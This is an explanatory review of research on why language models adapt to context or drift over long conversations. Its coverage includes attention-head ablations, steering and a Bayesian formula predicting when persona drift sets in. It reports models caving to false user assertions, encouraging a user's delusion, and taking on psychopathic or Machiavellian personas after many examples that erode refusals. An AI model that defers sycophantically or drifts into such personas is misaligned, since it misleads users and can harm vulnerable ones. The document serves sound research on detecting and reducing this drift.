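# Trade-offs between in-context adaptation and drift in long language model conversations

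## What adaptation and drift are, and how they could be linked

A large language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. A chat assistant uses such a model to continue the transcript of a conversation, and its replies depend heavily on what the transcript contains. After a few worked examples of an unfamiliar task, the model can often do the task correctly. If a user points out a mistake in a calculation, the model usually corrects its answer.

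The same sensitivity can also make a conversation harmful. In its research on the "assistant axis", Anthropic simulated a user whose beliefs about awakening an AI's consciousness grew more and more grandiose. Over the conversation, the open model Qwen 3 32B went from answering cautiously to encouraging the delusion. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li et al., 2026) calls adapting to context a "double-edged sword", and the practical question is whether anyone can reduce harmful drift without also reducing useful adaptation.

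### How a chat works, turn by turn

A turn is one user message and the model's reply. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, do not change between turns. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* calls each request "independent and stateless". Software maintains continuity by resending the whole transcript each time. At the tenth turn, the model receives the nine earlier user messages, its own nine replies and the new message, then computes a reply that becomes part of the input for turn eleven. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes the same process, with room for up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) in some models. When a conversation exceeds the limit, the software can summarise the older turns.

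A model's context is everything it reads before replying, including the developer's standing instructions, any documents, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. OpenAI's guide illustrates this with a knock-knock joke in which the developer types the assistant's line, "Who's there?" The model's next reply builds on that line even though no model wrote it. A mistake in an early reply likewise becomes part of the context for every later one.

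In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by its context, without any change to its weights. Many researchers use the term only for learning from demonstrations, as when a model is given "hello" paired with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then translates "goodbye" into French. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue for a much wider use. They say some in-context learning arises wherever the best possible predictions using the earlier text are better than the best possible from the current item and its position alone. This includes working out what a pronoun refers to, following instructions and playing a role. The wider sense suits long conversations, which contain all of these and rarely look like a list of demonstrations.

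After pre-training, the first stage of training, a model can continue text in the voice of almost any character. Post-training then shapes one character, the assistant. Anthropic explains in its account of persona selection that post-training promotes knowledgeable, helpful replies from the assistant and suppresses ineffective or harmful ones. A model's persona is the character whose replies it is producing at a given moment.

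Inside the model, text becomes long lists of numbers called activations, which one layer of the network after another transforms. Concepts often correspond to directions in the space of these numbers: activations for true statements, say, lie further along some line than activations for false ones. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, find such a direction *w* by subtracting one average from another:

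*w* = mean activation where the behaviour is present − mean activation where it is absent

A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept in activations, for example by measuring how far a new activation *h* reaches along a direction *w*. Steering uses the same direction to change the model's behaviour by replacing *h* with *h* + α*w* during use, where the number α sets how hard to push and which way. Attention heads move information from earlier text to the position where the model is producing its next word. To learn what a head contributes, researchers ablate it (switch it off) and see what changes.

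### Telling adaptation from drift

Adaptation is a change in a model's behavior, caused by the context, that serves the user's task or follows good evidence. Drift is also caused by the context, but it moves the model away from accuracy, safety or its assigned instructions without good evidence or a legitimate request to justify it. Adaptation and drift often occur together.

| In the context | Adaptation | Drift |
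|---|---|---|
| A user disputes an answer | The model gave 17 × 24 = 398. The user works out 340 + 68, and the model moves to 408. | The model gave 18 − 12 = 6. The user states that it is 5, and the model agrees. |
| Several documents | The model answers with a name from the relevant document. | The model answers with a name from an unrelated document. |
| A role | The user asks for a villain's lines in a play and gets them. | After weeks of intimate talk the model presents itself, unasked, as the user's partner. |
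| A long coding session | The model reuses file paths and error messages from earlier. | The model stops keeping to the output format that the developer set. |

The same context can cause both adaptation and drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) gave models long histories from real coding sessions. The histories made the models break format rules on requests that involved no tools. They also seemed to help the models continue the original task, a benefit the paper attributes to the file paths and error traces in the history. The evidence for this benefit is weaker (p = 0.063 for continuations of the same task).

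In both arithmetic examples, a user objects and the answer changes, so counting changed answers doesn't distinguish them. Telling them apart requires knowing that 408 is right and 5 is wrong. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) includes this kind of judgement in its definition of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user at the expense of sound judgement. A case must have a cue from the user, a shift towards the user, and "normative degradation", meaning that the reply got worse by some norm. *Drift No More?* (2025) tries to avoid such a judgement by defining drift as the turn-by-turn divergence between a model and a reference policy, but the judgement is then made in choosing the reference.

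Most experiments judge a change of answer against an answer key, which is the obvious standard but not quite the right one. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, instead judge the change by the support available when the model made it. A model can update reasonably and still end up wrong, for example by trusting a misprint in a reliable textbook. It can also reach the right answer by luck, if it gives in to a bare assertion that happens to be true.

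Bayes' rule shows how this standard would work if all the quantities were known. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a yes/no question with 70% confidence, and a source that is right 90% of the time says "no". The odds on "no" start at 30 to 70 and the source multiplies them by nine, which raises the probability of "no" to about 79%, so the answer should change. A user who is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which raises "no" to about 39%, so the model should become less confident but keep its answer. In real conversations these reliabilities are unknown, which is why Shapira and colleagues treat Bayes' rule as a reference point and test only clear cases. *BASIL* (2025) does score models against a Bayesian standard. It found that when a model moved too little on the evidence, social pressure from the user usually brought it closer to the right degree of belief, which the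 paper regards as two errors partly cancelling.

Requests complicate the picture too. If a user proposes a game in which every answer must be false, accuracy collapses and nothing has drifted.

### Three ways the two could be linked

The *inseparability hypothesis* holds that a single mechanism produces both adaptation and drift, and works the same way in both. If so, every method that lowers drift would also lower adaptation, and researchers could choose only how much of both to accept. Some evidence from model internals partly supports this. Shapira and colleagues searched two open models for the 1,000 weights that most supported deference to users, then for the 1,000 that most supported updating on reliable sources. About a third of the weights appeared on both lists. When the search for user deference was repeated with new examples, it found 70–85% of the same weights, so the overlap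 between the two behaviours is large but well short of complete.

Under the *distinguishing-feature hypothesis*, adaptation and drift also share one mechanism, but some feature distinguishes them, such as how reliable a source looks or whether the text presents a claim as fiction. An intervention could act on that feature and leave the rest unchanged. Training results give this some support. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) found that models trained only to resist persuasion lost the ability to accept right answers, while models trained on both kinds of case had the best overall accuracy. However, an intervention can use the feature only if it can detect it. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, tried to strengthen the model Qwen3-4B's hold on an answer only where a classifier judged the answer right. The classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones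 81% of the time, but the method added at most 0.4 points of accuracy, compared with the 6.9 it would have added with perfect knowledge of which answers were right.

The *separate-mechanisms hypothesis* holds that different components produce adaptation and drift, and that the ones causing drift can be switched off with little loss of ability. The best candidate for a separate drift mechanism is contextual entrainment, in which a model reuses words from its context even where they are irrelevant. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) identified attention heads responsible for this reuse and found that ablating them had at most a small effect on other abilities. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng, 2026) likewise reports interventions that reduce harmful copying and preserve simple in-context abilities.

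One hypothesis need not hold for all kinds of drift. Copying a name where it doesn't belong may have its own mechanism, while deferring to a mistaken user may involve the same mechanism as learning from a knowledgeable one.

### A test for separability

Measuring drift alone cannot decide between these hypotheses, because a model that ignores its context altogether would score perfectly. *Geometric Parrots* (2026), which challenged models that answer questions about images, shows that models with similar drift can differ in adaptation. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave in to false assertions least often, but it also accepted the fewest corrections. Grok 4.6 gave in about as rarely and accepted substantially more corrections.

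Adaptation and drift are separable, with respect to an intervention, when the intervention lowers measured drift and leaves separately measured adaptation unchanged. The test therefore needs two tasks. Take a drift task of questions that the model first answers correctly, where a user then asserts something false without support, and record how often the model gives up its answer. Take an adaptation task of questions that it first answers wrongly, where the user supplies a valid correction with reasons, and record how often the model adopts it. Run both tasks before and after the intervention. With invented numbers:

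| | Gives up a right answer (drift) | Adopts a valid correction (adaptation) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | 80% |
| After intervention A | 15% | 79% |
| After intervention B | 15% | 30% |

A and B are equally good if judged on drift alone. A passes the test, provided the tasks have enough questions. With 200 questions, a rate of 80% has a margin of error between five and six points either way, so "unchanged" would only mean no big loss. B has cut both rates to three eighths of what they were, so it has made the model less responsive to whatever the user writes.

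Overall accuracy can hide this. Lee gives a formula for the change in accuracy after a round of challenges, where *a* is the share of answers that were right beforehand, *c* the rate of correction and *k* the rate of caving in:

Δ = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

If 90% of answers start out right, the original model loses 28 points and the model after B loses only 10.5, so B looks like a clear improvement. B looks harmful if only half start out right, because the original model then gains 20 points and the model after B gains 7.5. Challenges help on balance when starting accuracy is below a break-even point, which the formula gives as *c*/(*c* + *k*). This point is 67% for both the original model and the model after B, and 84% after intervention A.

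Lee's steering experiment is a real case of B. The user challenged the model's answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Lee steered Qwen3-4B by adding to its activations a direction for holding on to right answers. Caving fell from 6.1% to zero, and correction fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. However, the model had to answer at once in that experiment. When Lee raised the limit on the unsteered model's replies from 96 tokens to 1,024, correction rose from 12.3% to 43.2%, while caving rose only from 8.4% to 13.6%. Results from short replies may therefore not hold for long ones.

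Passing a separability test is evidence that adaptation and drift can be separated on the tasks tested, but it leaves open whether the model has two mechanisms or one mechanism with a feature that distinguishes them. Failing is weaker evidence, because the intervention may have been too imprecise. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) found that agreement with whatever opinion a user voiced and agreement with true statements occupied distinct regions of activation space in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Steering against agreement still lowered the first by 89% and the second by 14%, so the steering vector could not exploit the distinction present in the activations. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) had modest success with a more careful version of steering, which removes the part of the steering direction shared with justified updating, but the gains varied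 between models.

The choice of adaptation task matters as much as the choice of intervention. Vennemeyer and colleagues raised a model's agreement with false claims and left its agreement with true claims nearly unchanged. This suggests that the two kinds of agreement are separable, but the study used only questions that the model already answered correctly on its own. Agreeing with a true claim therefore required no change of answer, and the result does not show that the model would still accept new corrections as readily. Shapira and colleagues did test for this. They set 1,000 weights of Llama-3.1-8B to zero, which cut the rate at which it yielded to unsupported users from 57% to 38% on new questions. The model still learned made-up labels from demonstrations about as well as before, scoring 88% on one task (previously 90%) and 43% on another (previously 42%). But a reliable source's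 correct answer shifted the model less than half as much as before (2.86 in log-odds, down from 6.14), a loss that the label tasks alone would not have revealed.

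## Copying from earlier text

The simplest way for earlier text to affect a reply is for the model to copy from it. Copying is useful when a programmer needs a file path repeated exactly, and harmful when the model puts a name from one document into an answer about another. Researchers have traced some of this copying to particular attention heads, so copying is a good case for testing whether drift has its own mechanism.

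### How an induction head works

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of attention heads that together continue a repeated pattern. If the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the heads make the model more likely to predict "sat" as the next word.

1. A *previous-token head*, in an earlier layer, adds to each position a record of the word before it. The activations at "sat" now also carry the information that "cat" came just before.
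2. An *induction head*, in a later layer, compares the current word, "cat", with these records. The record at "sat" matches, so the head attends to "sat".
3. The induction head raises the *logit* of "sat", the raw score that the model converts into a probability. "Sat" becomes more likely as the next word.

In general, if B followed A earlier, the pair of heads makes B more likely after the next A. This works for any A and B, including random tokens that never occurred together in training.

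Literal repetition is only a small part of in-context learning, but Olsson and colleagues proposed that similar heads also match text loosely, so that a model answers a new question much as it answered an earlier one like it. They suggested that such heads might account for most in-context learning, which they measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This gap grew sharply early in training, just as induction heads formed, and ablating the heads in small models greatly reduced it. The evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

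If they were right, adaptation and drift would probably not be separable, because ablating the heads that copy an irrelevant name would also stop the model from learning a task in context.

### Few-shot learning without copying

Later work suggests that few-shot learning (learning a task from a few demonstrations) depends mainly on heads other than induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, whose outputs encode the task being demonstrated. To find these heads, they shuffled the answers in the demonstrations so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They then replaced each head's output in turn with its average output on intact prompts, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. The sum of the best heads' outputs is a function vector. In most of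 the models, adding it to the activations restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling.

The study covered 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads did not overlap. Many heads still scored fairly high as both types, so Yin and Steinhardt ablated the induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. In models above a billion parameters, ablating the induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating the function-vector heads hurt it badly. Induction heads usually mattered more on the older measure, which compares how well a model predicts the 500th token and the 50th. That measure seems to capture how well a model repeats text, which is a different skill from learning a task.

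This favours the separate-mechanisms hypothesis, provided that an intervention leaves the heads that do both jobs intact. However, many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training, so Yin and Steinhardt speculated that learning to copy helps a model acquire the more complex function-vector mechanism.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested how much models need that stage. They trained a billion-parameter model using a method called HAPAX, which removed most of the incentive to copy. HAPAX left a token out of the training error if it completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the text. This excluded about 32% of tokens. After 5,000 training steps, the HAPAX model correctly continued a repeated random sequence 13% of the time, compared with 94% for an ordinary model.

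The HAPAX model could still learn from a few examples in its prompt. At the end of training, it averaged 19.5% across 34 test tasks, such as producing "Cairo" after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", while the ordinary model averaged 20.6%. When the examples never contained the right answer, so that copying could not help, the HAPAX model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%.

However, the HAPAX model usually did worse when the answer was in the prompt. It also predicted ordinary text less well, because ordinary text often repeats. So a model can learn a rule without being good at copying, but in many conversations copying is the adaptation the user wants.

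Ablating literal copying may also leave models able to repeat earlier ideas in other words. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a second kind of induction head, which copies whole words by meaning and supports tasks such as translation. Ablating the heads that copy individual tokens made models paraphrase text they would otherwise have repeated verbatim. An irrelevant idea could presumably persist in the same way.

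### Copying false demonstrations

Demonstrations with wrong answers test whether a model copies from its prompt or relies on its training. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models classification tasks and swapped the labels in the demonstrations consistently, so that every vegetable might be labelled "sport". Across 14 datasets, GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model, averaged 65.5% accuracy with correct labels and 37.4% with swapped ones.

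Halawi and colleagues then read GPT-J's provisional answer after each layer. Accuracy was similar for correct and swapped labels until about layer 13, then diverged. They traced part of the later loss of accuracy to *false induction heads*. When the new item is "beet", such a head attends to the "sport" labels that followed "tomato", "garlic" and "kale", and makes "sport" a more likely answer.

Ablating five of these heads, about 1% of the total, reduced the accuracy gap between correct and swapped labels by an average of 38.9%, with only a small loss of accuracy on correct labels. The five heads were identified on a toy task, but ablating them also helped on real datasets. The effect was weaker when only half the labels were wrong, closing 15% of the gap on average and widening it on some datasets. Removing all the late attention heads raised GPT-J's accuracy on swapped labels by ten points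 but did not improve that of the larger GPT-NeoX.

The test of adaptation here is also rather easy. GPT-J can use what it already knows about vegetables when the labels are correct, so a good score is weak evidence that it can still learn something new from demonstrations. Swapped labels can also be legitimate, since a user may want to define an unusual rule. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied one such rule, addition in which every answer is off by one. It found that models handle this task and false demonstrations similarly, completing one step and then inferring a second from its result. If the same heads infer the second step in both cases, ablating them would protect a model from false examples but also stop it from following the user's rule. Made-up labels, like those Shapira and colleagues used, would be a better test of adaptation.

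### Contextual entrainment

An induction head needs a matching word before it copies anything. Contextual entrainment is broader: *Llama See, Llama Do* found that a token becomes more likely simply because it appeared earlier. The effect on a token *t* is the change in its logit when some context comes before the query:

Δ(*t*) = logit(*t* | context and query) − logit(*t* | query alone)

For example, after "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", the logit of "Tokyo" is higher than it would be without the first sentence, although the answer is Beijing. An induction head could also contribute here, because "is" comes just before both "Tokyo" and the answer. Random words give cleaner evidence of entrainment. Putting the word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes makes "Promotion" a more likely answer. On prompts of this kind, the random word's average probability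 in Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.03% to 0.35%. The word was still very unlikely, so entrainment can be easy to measure without changing the model's reply.

The context that causes entrainment can also help a model adapt. Llama-3.1-8B tended to continue "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "love" or "football". After a sentence saying that Russia's primary language is Russian, its top answers included "Spanish". The added sentence showed that the answer should be a language, but through entrainment it also made the model more likely to repeat "Russian".

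*Llama See, Llama Do* came close to separating the two effects in its main case, questions about capital cities. It found 36 heads, out of 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B, whose ablation reduced entrainment. The logits show how a sentence about another country's capital affected each answer:

| | Change in the right capital's logit | Change in the wrong capital's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | +1.17 | +4.24 |
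| After ablation | +1.72 | +0.14 |

After ablation, the sentence still promoted the right answer but barely promoted the wrong one. The search favoured this result because it selected heads whose ablation widened the gap between the two answers, but the figures come from examples the search had not used.

The ablation's effects on other tasks are less clear than the paper suggests. Average accuracy on ten subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell only from 56.3% to 55.5%. With five demonstrations of a translation task, the right answer was among the model's top three 97.2% of the time, down from 98.6%. But when the model was asked which country a landmark is in, its first answer was right only 54.5% of the time, down from 72.0%. The paper prefers top-three scores because it considers first answers too unstable. Yet the ablated model's top-three and top-ten scores are identical on all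 15 factual relations, which looks like a mistake in the table.

### A shared set of copying heads

*Llama See, Llama Do* found different heads for different relations, such as countries and capitals or fruits and colours. An intervention that needed a separate list of heads for each relation would be hard to use in a conversation that mixes relations. Zheng and Jiajun Shi later reported that many of the heads are shared across relations.

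They used Llama-3.1-8B and 19 types of relation. Like the Tokyo example, each test prompt put a true statement about one subject before a query about another. To find the heads responsible, they gave every head an adjustable on/off switch and kept the model's weights fixed. They then optimised the switches to favour the right answer over the distractor ("Tokyo" in the example), with a penalty for turning off many heads. The 80 highest-ranked heads from each search formed a set. Searching on one relation gave a set specific to that relation, and searching on a balanced mixture of relations gave the shared set.

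To score a set, Zheng and Shi used the margin *M*, the right answer's logit minus the distractor's. Recovery is the margin gained by ablation divided by the margin lost to the distractor:

recovery = (*M* with distractor after ablation − *M* with distractor) / (*M* without distractor − *M* with distractor)

Suppose the margin is 8 without the distractor and 4 with it. If ablation raises it to 7, that restores 3 of the 4 lost points, so recovery is 0.75. The table gives average recovery and how often the right answer was among the model's top three on a separate set of questions without distractors.

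| Heads ablated | Recovery | Right answer in top three, no distractor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 82.9% |
| Shared set | 1.464 | 84.1% |
| Relation-specific sets | 1.404 | 78.5% |
| Heads that relation-specific searches rarely found | 0.082 | – |
| Random heads | −0.091 | – |

The shared set did slightly better than sets tailored to each relation. Of its 80 heads, 75 also appeared in at least one relation-specific set. Heads that the relation-specific searches rarely found had almost no effect. Zheng and Shi found a similar overlap in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The relation-specific sets were still somewhat specialised, as each worked best on the relation it was found on and less well on unrelated ones.

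A recovery above 1 means ablation raised the margin above its value before the distractor appeared. In the invented example, a final margin of 10 would give 6/4, or 1.5. A value above 1 doesn't mean the model corrected more errors than the distractor caused, because recovery compares logits and the top answer may never have changed.

Part of the excess seems unrelated to the distractor. An appendix lists a "clean harm" of −0.99 for the shared set, which apparently means that ablation also raised the margin by 0.99 on prompts without a distractor. The average gain on prompts with a distractor was 4.90. Subtracting 0.99 leaves 3.91, close to the average loss of 3.86 that the distractors caused. This rough calculation suggests that ablation roughly cancels the distractor's effect and also favors right answers with or without a distractor.

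A gentler intervention had a smaller effect. For 100 prompts, Zheng and Shi kept the heads on but replaced the heads' outputs at the answer position with those from the same query without the distractor. This recovered 60% of the lost margin. The shared heads therefore carry much of the distractor's influence, though 60% may be a better estimate of how much than 1.464.

### What the ablation costs

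Ablating the shared set left ordinary factual completion intact on average, as the table shows. Ablating the relation-specific sets did more damage. The model's top-three accuracy at naming a star's constellation fell from 85.6% to 41.7% when the set for countries and capitals was ablated, but rose slightly to 87.8% when the shared set was ablated. Zheng and Shi suggest that a search on one relation also picks up heads that recall facts. A search across many relations favours heads that reduce copying in all of them.

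The evidence on few-shot learning is thinner. In spelling correction and translation, the correct answer was always among the top ten both before and after ablation, so these tasks were too easy to reveal a moderate loss. Zheng and Shi also ran 272 harder prompts, in which the model had to learn an arbitrary mapping from the context. Ablation left top-one accuracy at 31.6%, but lowered top-three accuracy from 39.7% to 38.6% and top-ten accuracy from 66.9% to 61.0%. The largest losses came on mappings to nonsense labels, which is a warning sign because the model can learn these labels only from its context.

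The shared set therefore comes close to passing the separability test, but only on narrow tasks. Every answer was a single token, each relation had only two sentence templates, and all three models had only seven or eight billion parameters. Zheng and Shi also kept only prompts where the distractor clearly lowered the margin, which excludes cases where earlier text helps. None of the prompts was a conversation, so it is unknown whether these heads matter over many turns, for instance when a model repeats its own errors.

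Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, went further by studying whole sentences and including post-trained models. They ablated the heads found by at least half of their relation-specific searches, between 2% and 4% of each model's total, which roughly halved entrainment. They also counted right answers, which reflects behaviour better than a margin does. For the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, an irrelevant sentence lowered accuracy from 82.8% to 77.7%, and ablation brought it back to 82.2%. On questions with no irrelevant sentence, ablation lowered accuracy by an average of 2.3 points across six models, with most of the loss in those without post-training. All the questions were factual, so the result does not show that few-shot learning survived ablation.

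It is also uncertain how far any of this applies to larger models. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured entrainment in models with between 111 million and 13 billion parameters. As size increased, the boost that a false statement gave to its wrong answer fell from 9.69 logits to 2.30, while the boost to a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. Kukreja and colleagues think that larger models copy more strongly but are also better at filtering out text that conflicts with what they know, which doesn't help with random words because they don't conflict with anything. They did not look for the heads involved. If they are right, larger models already use a distinguishing feature, conflict with what they know, to limit one kind of drift, and an intervention on copying heads would be most useful where that filtering fails.

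## Treating the conversation as evidence

A model can pick up a pattern from earlier text without copying its wording. After dozens of answers from a cynical character, for instance, it may answer a new question cynically in new wording. A popular explanation is that the model treats its context as evidence about what kind of text it is reading, then continues that kind of text. Under this account, adaptation and drift are the same process applied to different evidence, and a fairly simple formula predicts when the model's behaviour will switch.

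### Inferring a hidden concept

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) introduced this idea. A biography usually gives a person's name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well during pre-training, a model has to infer that it is reading a biography. Xie and colleagues call a hidden property like this a *concept*. The prompt "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was" is an odd biography, but the usual step from name to nationality explains it well, so the model continues with "Polish".

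An ideal predictor would consider every possible concept and weight each by its probability given the prompt:

p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

By Bayes' rule, p(concept | prompt) is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. The *prior* is the concept's probability before the model reads the prompt, and the *likelihood* is the probability of the prompt given the concept. Each new example shifts the odds towards the concepts that predict it best. After enough examples, one concept has nearly all the probability, and the model appears to have learned a task.

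Xie and colleagues proved that an ideal predictor approaches the best possible accuracy as examples accumulate, but only under strong assumptions. The training text must come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, simple random processes that move between unseen states and produce a word from each. The right concept must also differ enough from the others to outweigh the oddness of a prompt made of unrelated examples. Small networks trained on artificial text of this kind did learn in context. As *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out, these results do not establish a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language.

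*Meandering on Manifolds*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, extends the idea from lists of examples to running text. Researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate six emotions after each sentence of a story. The ratings shifted with the plot, and so did the model's activations when nobody asked about emotions.

A concept could be "give the person's nationality" or "speak as a cynic". Bayes' rule applies in the same way whether the user wants the concept or the conversation has drifted into it. The account is therefore close to the inseparability hypothesis.

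### A formula for examples and steering

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the account into a formula with four adjustable numbers. They consider only a target concept *c*, such as a particular persona, and its complement *c*′, which covers everything else. The formula uses log odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of *c* divided by the probability of *c*′, because Bayes' rule then becomes a sum:

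log odds after context = log prior odds + log [p(context | *c*) / p(context | *c*′)]

The prior odds don't depend on the context, so their logarithm is a constant, *b*, which is negative when the concept starts out unlikely.

The last term is the evidence from the context. Suppose the context holds *N* examples, all of which fit *c* and contradict *c*′. An ideal learner would gain the same evidence from each, so the term would grow in proportion to *N*. Real models gain less from later examples. Earlier research found, for instance, that a model's refusals weaken along a power law as harmful examples are added. Bigelow and colleagues therefore multiply the evidence by a discount proportional to *N*^(−α), which gives γ*N*^(1−α). Here γ sets how strongly examples count, and α sets how quickly the effect of each additional example shrinks.

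Steering adds a third term. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the log odds of a concept rise in a straight line as activations move along the concept's direction. Adding *m* times that direction then raises the log odds by a fixed amount, *a*·*m*, whatever the context contains. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a compatible result for a simplified model, in which steering reweights each token's probability by an exponential factor. The complete formula is:

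log odds = *a*·*m* + *b* + γ*N*^(1−α)

The probability of the concept is 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)). (An intermediate equation in the paper has a stray minus sign, but the final formula has the signs shown here.) The model is as likely to follow *c* as *c*′ when the log odds are zero. Solving for *N* gives the crossover point:

*N*\* = [−(*a*·*m* + *b*) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

With *b* = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the evidence is the square root of *N*. The table also gives the result of steering that lowers the log odds by 2.

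| Examples | Log odds | Probability | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |
| 16 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 36 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 64 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Without steering, the crossover comes at 36 examples, and steering moves it to 64. The first 16 examples raise the unsteered probability by only 12 points, and the next 48 raise it by 76. So a model can look stable for a long time and then change quickly, even though the evidence has been building up steadily.

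### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They gave each model up to 128 earlier answers that all fitted a persona, then asked it yes/no questions about whether it would say a particular statement. Three personas were harmful (psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic) and two were nihilistic. For each persona, they fitted the formula's four numbers to the results at some steering strengths and predicted the results at the others.

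For Llama, predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98, and predicted and actual crossover points had a correlation of 0.97. The other two models gave similar results, although Qwen's crossover correlation was lower, at 0.91. The formula also worked for Llama-3.1-70B, which took on the personas after only a few examples.

Harmless behaviour followed the same form of curve. The correlation was 0.87 for traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science or music. It was 0.96 for a task in which the model had to learn swapped meanings of the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" from examples. The model needed many more examples to learn the labels than to take on a persona. So the formula describes both a useful adaptation, learning a user's unusual labels, and a harmful drift into a psychopathic persona, with different parameter values.

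The high correlations are weaker evidence for the formula than they seem. They measure how well it filled in missing steering strengths for personas it had already been fitted to, which is easier than predicting a new persona or a much longer context. Many of the probabilities were also close to 1, where almost any S-shaped curve would fit. The data were averages over 100 random sequences of examples, so a single conversation could switch much earlier or later than the formula predicts. The formula failed altogether under very strong steering, where the answers drifted towards an even split between yes and no.

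A good fit also doesn't show that a model computes anything like Bayes' rule. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compares a similar Bayesian formula with three non-Bayesian curves on seven models of up to 405 billion parameters. The average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian formula and between 0.160 and 0.168 for the others. But in toy models, the Bayesian formula extrapolated best when the researchers fitted each curve to the first 5% of the data. Arora and colleagues conclude only that the models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian learning.

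### Lowering the prior or the evidence

If the formula is roughly right, making a harmful persona less likely at the start only delays it. Post-training that lowers *b*, or constant steering against the persona, doesn't change how strongly each further example counts as evidence for it. Lowering γ weakens that evidence, but if γ is lowered for every concept, the model also learns more slowly from the user's examples.

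We can compare the harmful persona above with a harmless task that starts at *b* = −2 and has the same γ = 1 and α = 0.5.

| Change | Crossover for the persona | Crossover for the harmless task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 examples | 4 examples |
| *b* lowered to −12 for the persona only | 144 | 4 |
| γ halved for both | 144 | 16 |
| γ reduced to zero for both | never | never |
| γ reduced to zero for the persona only | never | 4 |

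Lowering *b* for the persona would pass the separability test if the test used 64 examples. The persona's probability would fall from 0.88 to 0.02, and the harmless task would be unaffected. With 200 examples, the persona's probability would be 0.89 even with the lower *b*. A claim that adaptation and drift are separable should therefore state the context length tested. Delaying the persona may still be useful, since many conversations end long before the crossover.

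The last row has the best outcome, but it is unclear whether anyone can achieve it. The formula allows γ to vary, because Bigelow and colleagues fitted it separately for each persona. Narcissism needed more examples than the other personas and responded less to mild steering, perhaps because its examples gave a weaker signal. However, they observed this difference without causing it.

Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Tuning lowered the prior probability of unsafe behaviour, but the behaviour still returned when the model was given enough examples.

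Arora and colleagues took toy models that had learned five tasks, fine-tuned them on one, and measured the effect on the other four. A little training mostly changed the priors. More training also damaged what the models had learned about the other four tasks, though larger models needed more training before this happened. This shows that training can weaken what a model would otherwise relearn from context, but the experiment treated all four tasks as unwanted, so it couldn't show whether a harmless task would survive. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, also damaged the favoured task.

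Steering may not be selective either. *Stories in Space* (2026) found that steering a model towards sadness also changed how much anger it detected in a story. Enough examples can also outweigh constant steering. This might not be true of activation capping, which limits how far activations can move along a direction.

### Can a long enough prompt elicit any behaviour?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argued that if training makes a behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt can bring it back. They treat a model as a mixture of two components, one ill-behaved and one well-behaved. Call the starting weight of the ill-behaved component *w*. (The paper uses α, β and γ, but with different meanings from those in Bigelow and colleagues' formula.)

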